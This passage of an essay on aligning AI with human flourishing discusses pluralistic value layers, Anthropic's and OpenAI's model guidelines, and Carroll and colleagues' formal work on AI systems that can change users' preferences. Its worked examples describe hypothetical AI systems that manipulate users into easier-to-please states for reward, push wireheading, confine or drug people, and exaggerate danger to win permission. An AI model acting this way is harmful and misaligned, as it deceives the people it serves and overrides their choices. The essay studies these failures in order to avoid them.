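- a shift from impulsive desires to desires the user endorses on reflection
- whether a user who gets help with a task also learns to do it alone.

Whether people learn to manage alone is a much better measure than a thumbs-up, because a teacher or employer can check it without asking the AI. A sense of autonomy is a poor measure, because people in Nozick's experience machine would have it too. The paper ends by calling for flourishing metrics that machines can understand, based partly on neuroscience. If developers reward an AI for scoring well on these metrics, Goodhart's law applies as it does to any other proxy. The metrics are safer if people use them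 to inspect AI systems and nobody trains the systems on them.

### Many centres of oversight

Laukkonen and colleagues think some central control is workable for safety rules but not for positive alignment. Knowledge of what makes a life good is local and scattered, so they expect any central attempt to define it to end in paternalism or authoritarianism. They complain that a handful of scientists largely determine the values of today's leading models. They also object to China's legal requirement that generative AI follow the Communist Party's core socialist values.

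Their remedy is to separate a model's general abilities from a layer of values on top. Charities, professional bodies and local communities could write their own layers, and users could switch between them. Independent auditors would check whether a system follows the values its provider advertises.

In a trial with Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited about 1,000 members of the public to draft principles for a language model. The resulting model showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. But the participants drafted a single set of principles, which is different from letting many communities each write their own.

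Having many centres would limit the damage from a bad wellbeing clause, because if one community's definition went wrong, fewer people would suffer and neighbouring communities would provide a comparison. This works only if the communities' AI systems differ. The paper cites research in which standard alignment training made models' answers less varied and less representative of human opinion, so communities that all build on the same model may share its faults. Users also often pick the chatbot that flatters them, which is a problem for a market in values.

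Communities can be paternalistic too. In one of the paper's examples, a parent buys a home-schooling package from an educational charity, and the child whose flourishing is at stake doesn't choose it. Adults who reject a community's values can leave it, which they couldn't do if an AI governed the whole world.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Two AI companies have published detailed descriptions of how they want their models to treat people. In the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should try to fix it that way. Anthropic also wants Claude to give appropriate weight to users' long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

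The constitution allows the kinds of reliance on AI that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it, but probably does if they have said they want to become a better programmer. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

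OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The five values it chose are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. The update also explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what people want.

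Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks its models to maximise wellbeing. Anthropic lists it among several things Claude has to balance, while OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and adds agency and care. The two approaches differ mostly in emphasis. Anthropic's wording gives a model more room to act on its own view of what is good for someone, which increases the risk of paternalism. OpenAI's wording gives more weight to what the person intends, which helps less when that intention is itself the problem.

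Users can define their own flourishing only within limits that the companies set. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can help shape, but it still writes the Spec. These documents also don't guarantee how the models behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution's ideals. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and criticised many of its new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach much about difficult cases.

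These documents cover assistants, and a guardian of humanity would be a very different product. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

### What consent rules out

A rule requiring each person's free consent lets anyone refuse, as with the experience machine, and stops the AI from locking up or drugging those who do. It therefore protects minorities better than Goertzel's majority clause.

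The weakness is that an AI can respect people's wishes while changing what they wish for. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that chatbots already push back on requests and mildly scold their users, which they say subtly influences a culture's norms. Stronger effects on individuals are rare, but *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage* includes cases in which users adopted false beliefs with an AI's help. The reflection test has the same weakness, since a person who has confided in an AI every night for a year may sincerely endorse the habit partly because of what the AI said.

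### Preferences that an AI can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which preferences an AI should serve when its own actions can change them. In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions are hers, so telling the AI to respect her choices doesn't settle what it should do.

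In another version, the developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues extend a standard mathematical model called a Markov decision process, in which an AI moves between states of the world by taking actions and receives a reward at each step. They add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best under every θ the person could reach.

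In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first values each showing at −100. After the first one he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further showing at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, an AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

from n showings. It gains from converting him once n is greater than 2. Ten showings earn 800, although the original Bob would value the same ten at −1,000.

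Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which the AI can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. An AI that adds up satisfaction as it occurs, and plans far enough ahead, will always make the switch if the changed person would be more satisfied, on average over the long run, than the unchanged person could ever be. A gain of 1 unit of satisfaction per day would make up for a one-off loss of 1,000 units in less than three years. An AI with a mandate to look after humanity for centuries would have plenty of time to make up for any such loss from changing people.

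Making a system plan less far ahead isn't a reliable fix, because a system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait. Looking further ahead can let it learn that clickbait makes people stop trusting its recommendations.

#### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues then compared eight objectives for an AI whose users can change.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main problem |
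|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each moment | rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | ignores what they wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | those they would have developed without the AI | gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each moment, with no AI influence on how they develop | may allow little beyond inaction |
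| Myopic reward | the person's now, with no planning ahead | allows clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | one set that the designers consider correct | someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | every set the person could come to have | may allow only inaction |

All eight objectives either permit influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be of much use. Standard training on human ratings most resembles the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

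Carroll and colleagues show the limits of relying on people's original preferences to protect them from rewiring, as Muehlhauser and Helm's ideal-preference approach could. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he has never pursued it. An AI serving his initial preferences would push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it, rating it −10 per step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved.

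The same choice arises when users define flourishing for themselves. If they can revise their goals at any time, the AI serves the people they have become, and it may have helped change them. If the AI holds them to their earlier goals, they can't change their minds.

ParetoUD is the most cautious objective on the list. The AI may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. Among the plans that pass this test, it must choose one that no other passing plan beats by being better for some versions and worse for none. This works well when life without the AI is tolerable, but a survival mandate assumes it might not be.

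Suppose humanity would die out without the AI, and every version of a person rates extinction 0. The person as they are now rates a free society 10 and drugged confinement 1. The person the drugs would create rates the free society 5 and drugged confinement 10. Both versions prefer either plan to extinction, so both plans pass, but the two versions disagree about which plan is better. The most cautious rule would therefore allow the AI to choose the drugs.

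#### How far the argument goes

These examples are small, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers. They also assume that the AI knows every possible reward function and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, which is hard to define for a system already built into people's lives. Knowing the reward functions doesn't remove the difficulty. The mathematics of Bob's case would be the same if the AI gave him piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved, yet most people would approve of the lessons and not the conspiracy theories.

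Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences. Laukkonen and colleagues take a later approach from 2025 work by Zhi-Xuan and others, in which preferences are evidence of what people need and an AI is judged by the standards of its role. An AI tutor would follow the professional ethics of teaching, so it could try to make a pupil enjoy mathematics but not deceive the pupil to do it. This is a promising way to separate education from manipulation, but it also means choosing a privileged standard, and no profession has settled how an AI that guards everyone should behave.

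### Choosing the drip

Even if an AI never influences anyone's wishes, some people may freely ask for constant pleasure. An AI that deferred to people's choices would have given Synofzik's patient the higher voltage that his doctor refused, and it would probably have agreed again when he returned for more. Each time he asked, the previous setting would already have altered his brain.

Laukkonen and colleagues reject the idea that an AI should satisfy preferences whether or not they are appropriate. But they don't say when it may resist a person's wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing, or who has the authority to decide. If the AI refuses a competent adult the drip, it imposes its own view of a good life on them, but if it agrees, letting people define their own flourishing can end in wireheading.

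One compromise is to let people bind themselves in advance. Someone could ask for the drip on the condition that the AI switches it off after a year, whatever they say by then. When the year is up they might beg to continue, which puts the AI in the same position as Alice's assistant. Here the AI has a good reason to follow the earlier instruction, because the person can still choose to go back on the drip after coming off it, but may never again be able to consider leaving if they stay on.

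Allowing a few people to choose the drip seems less dangerous than giving an AI the authority to overrule everyone's idea of a good life. But if most of humanity chose it, few people would be left to raise children or to run Laukkonen and colleagues' many centres of oversight, and the AI would lose most of the people who could correct it. A survival mandate would give the AI a reason to encourage people to choose the drip, as it would for Goertzel's Nanny, so the AI should not be allowed to advertise the drip or be rewarded when people choose it.

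### Choosing risk

Deferring to people's choices can also conflict with a survival mandate. The conflict is mild when people risk only their own lives, at least if the mandate covers only extinction.

Deferring to people is harder to justify when their choices put everyone else at risk. If 100 laboratories each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing human extinction, each director could reasonably regard the risk from one laboratory as tiny. The combined risk would be about 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. An AI that deferred to each director would have to accept that combined risk, even though the directors would be choosing for billions of people who haven't agreed to it.

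Laukkonen and colleagues would keep safety limits in place and let people decide how to live within them. This is sensible for a chatbot that refuses to help with weapons, but less reassuring for an AI with a survival mandate. If safety always comes first, the AI can tighten the limits until people are back in guarded quarters, but giving individual choice priority every time would let one reckless person endanger everyone.

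People could instead decide together how much risk to accept. Voters might well accept the free society's lower survival score in the worked ranking to stay free. They might also close the laboratories and keep everything else. Future generations can't vote, so the decision would still leave out most of the people it affects. The voters would also need risk estimates from someone other than the AI, because the AI could exaggerate the danger to get permission to confine them.
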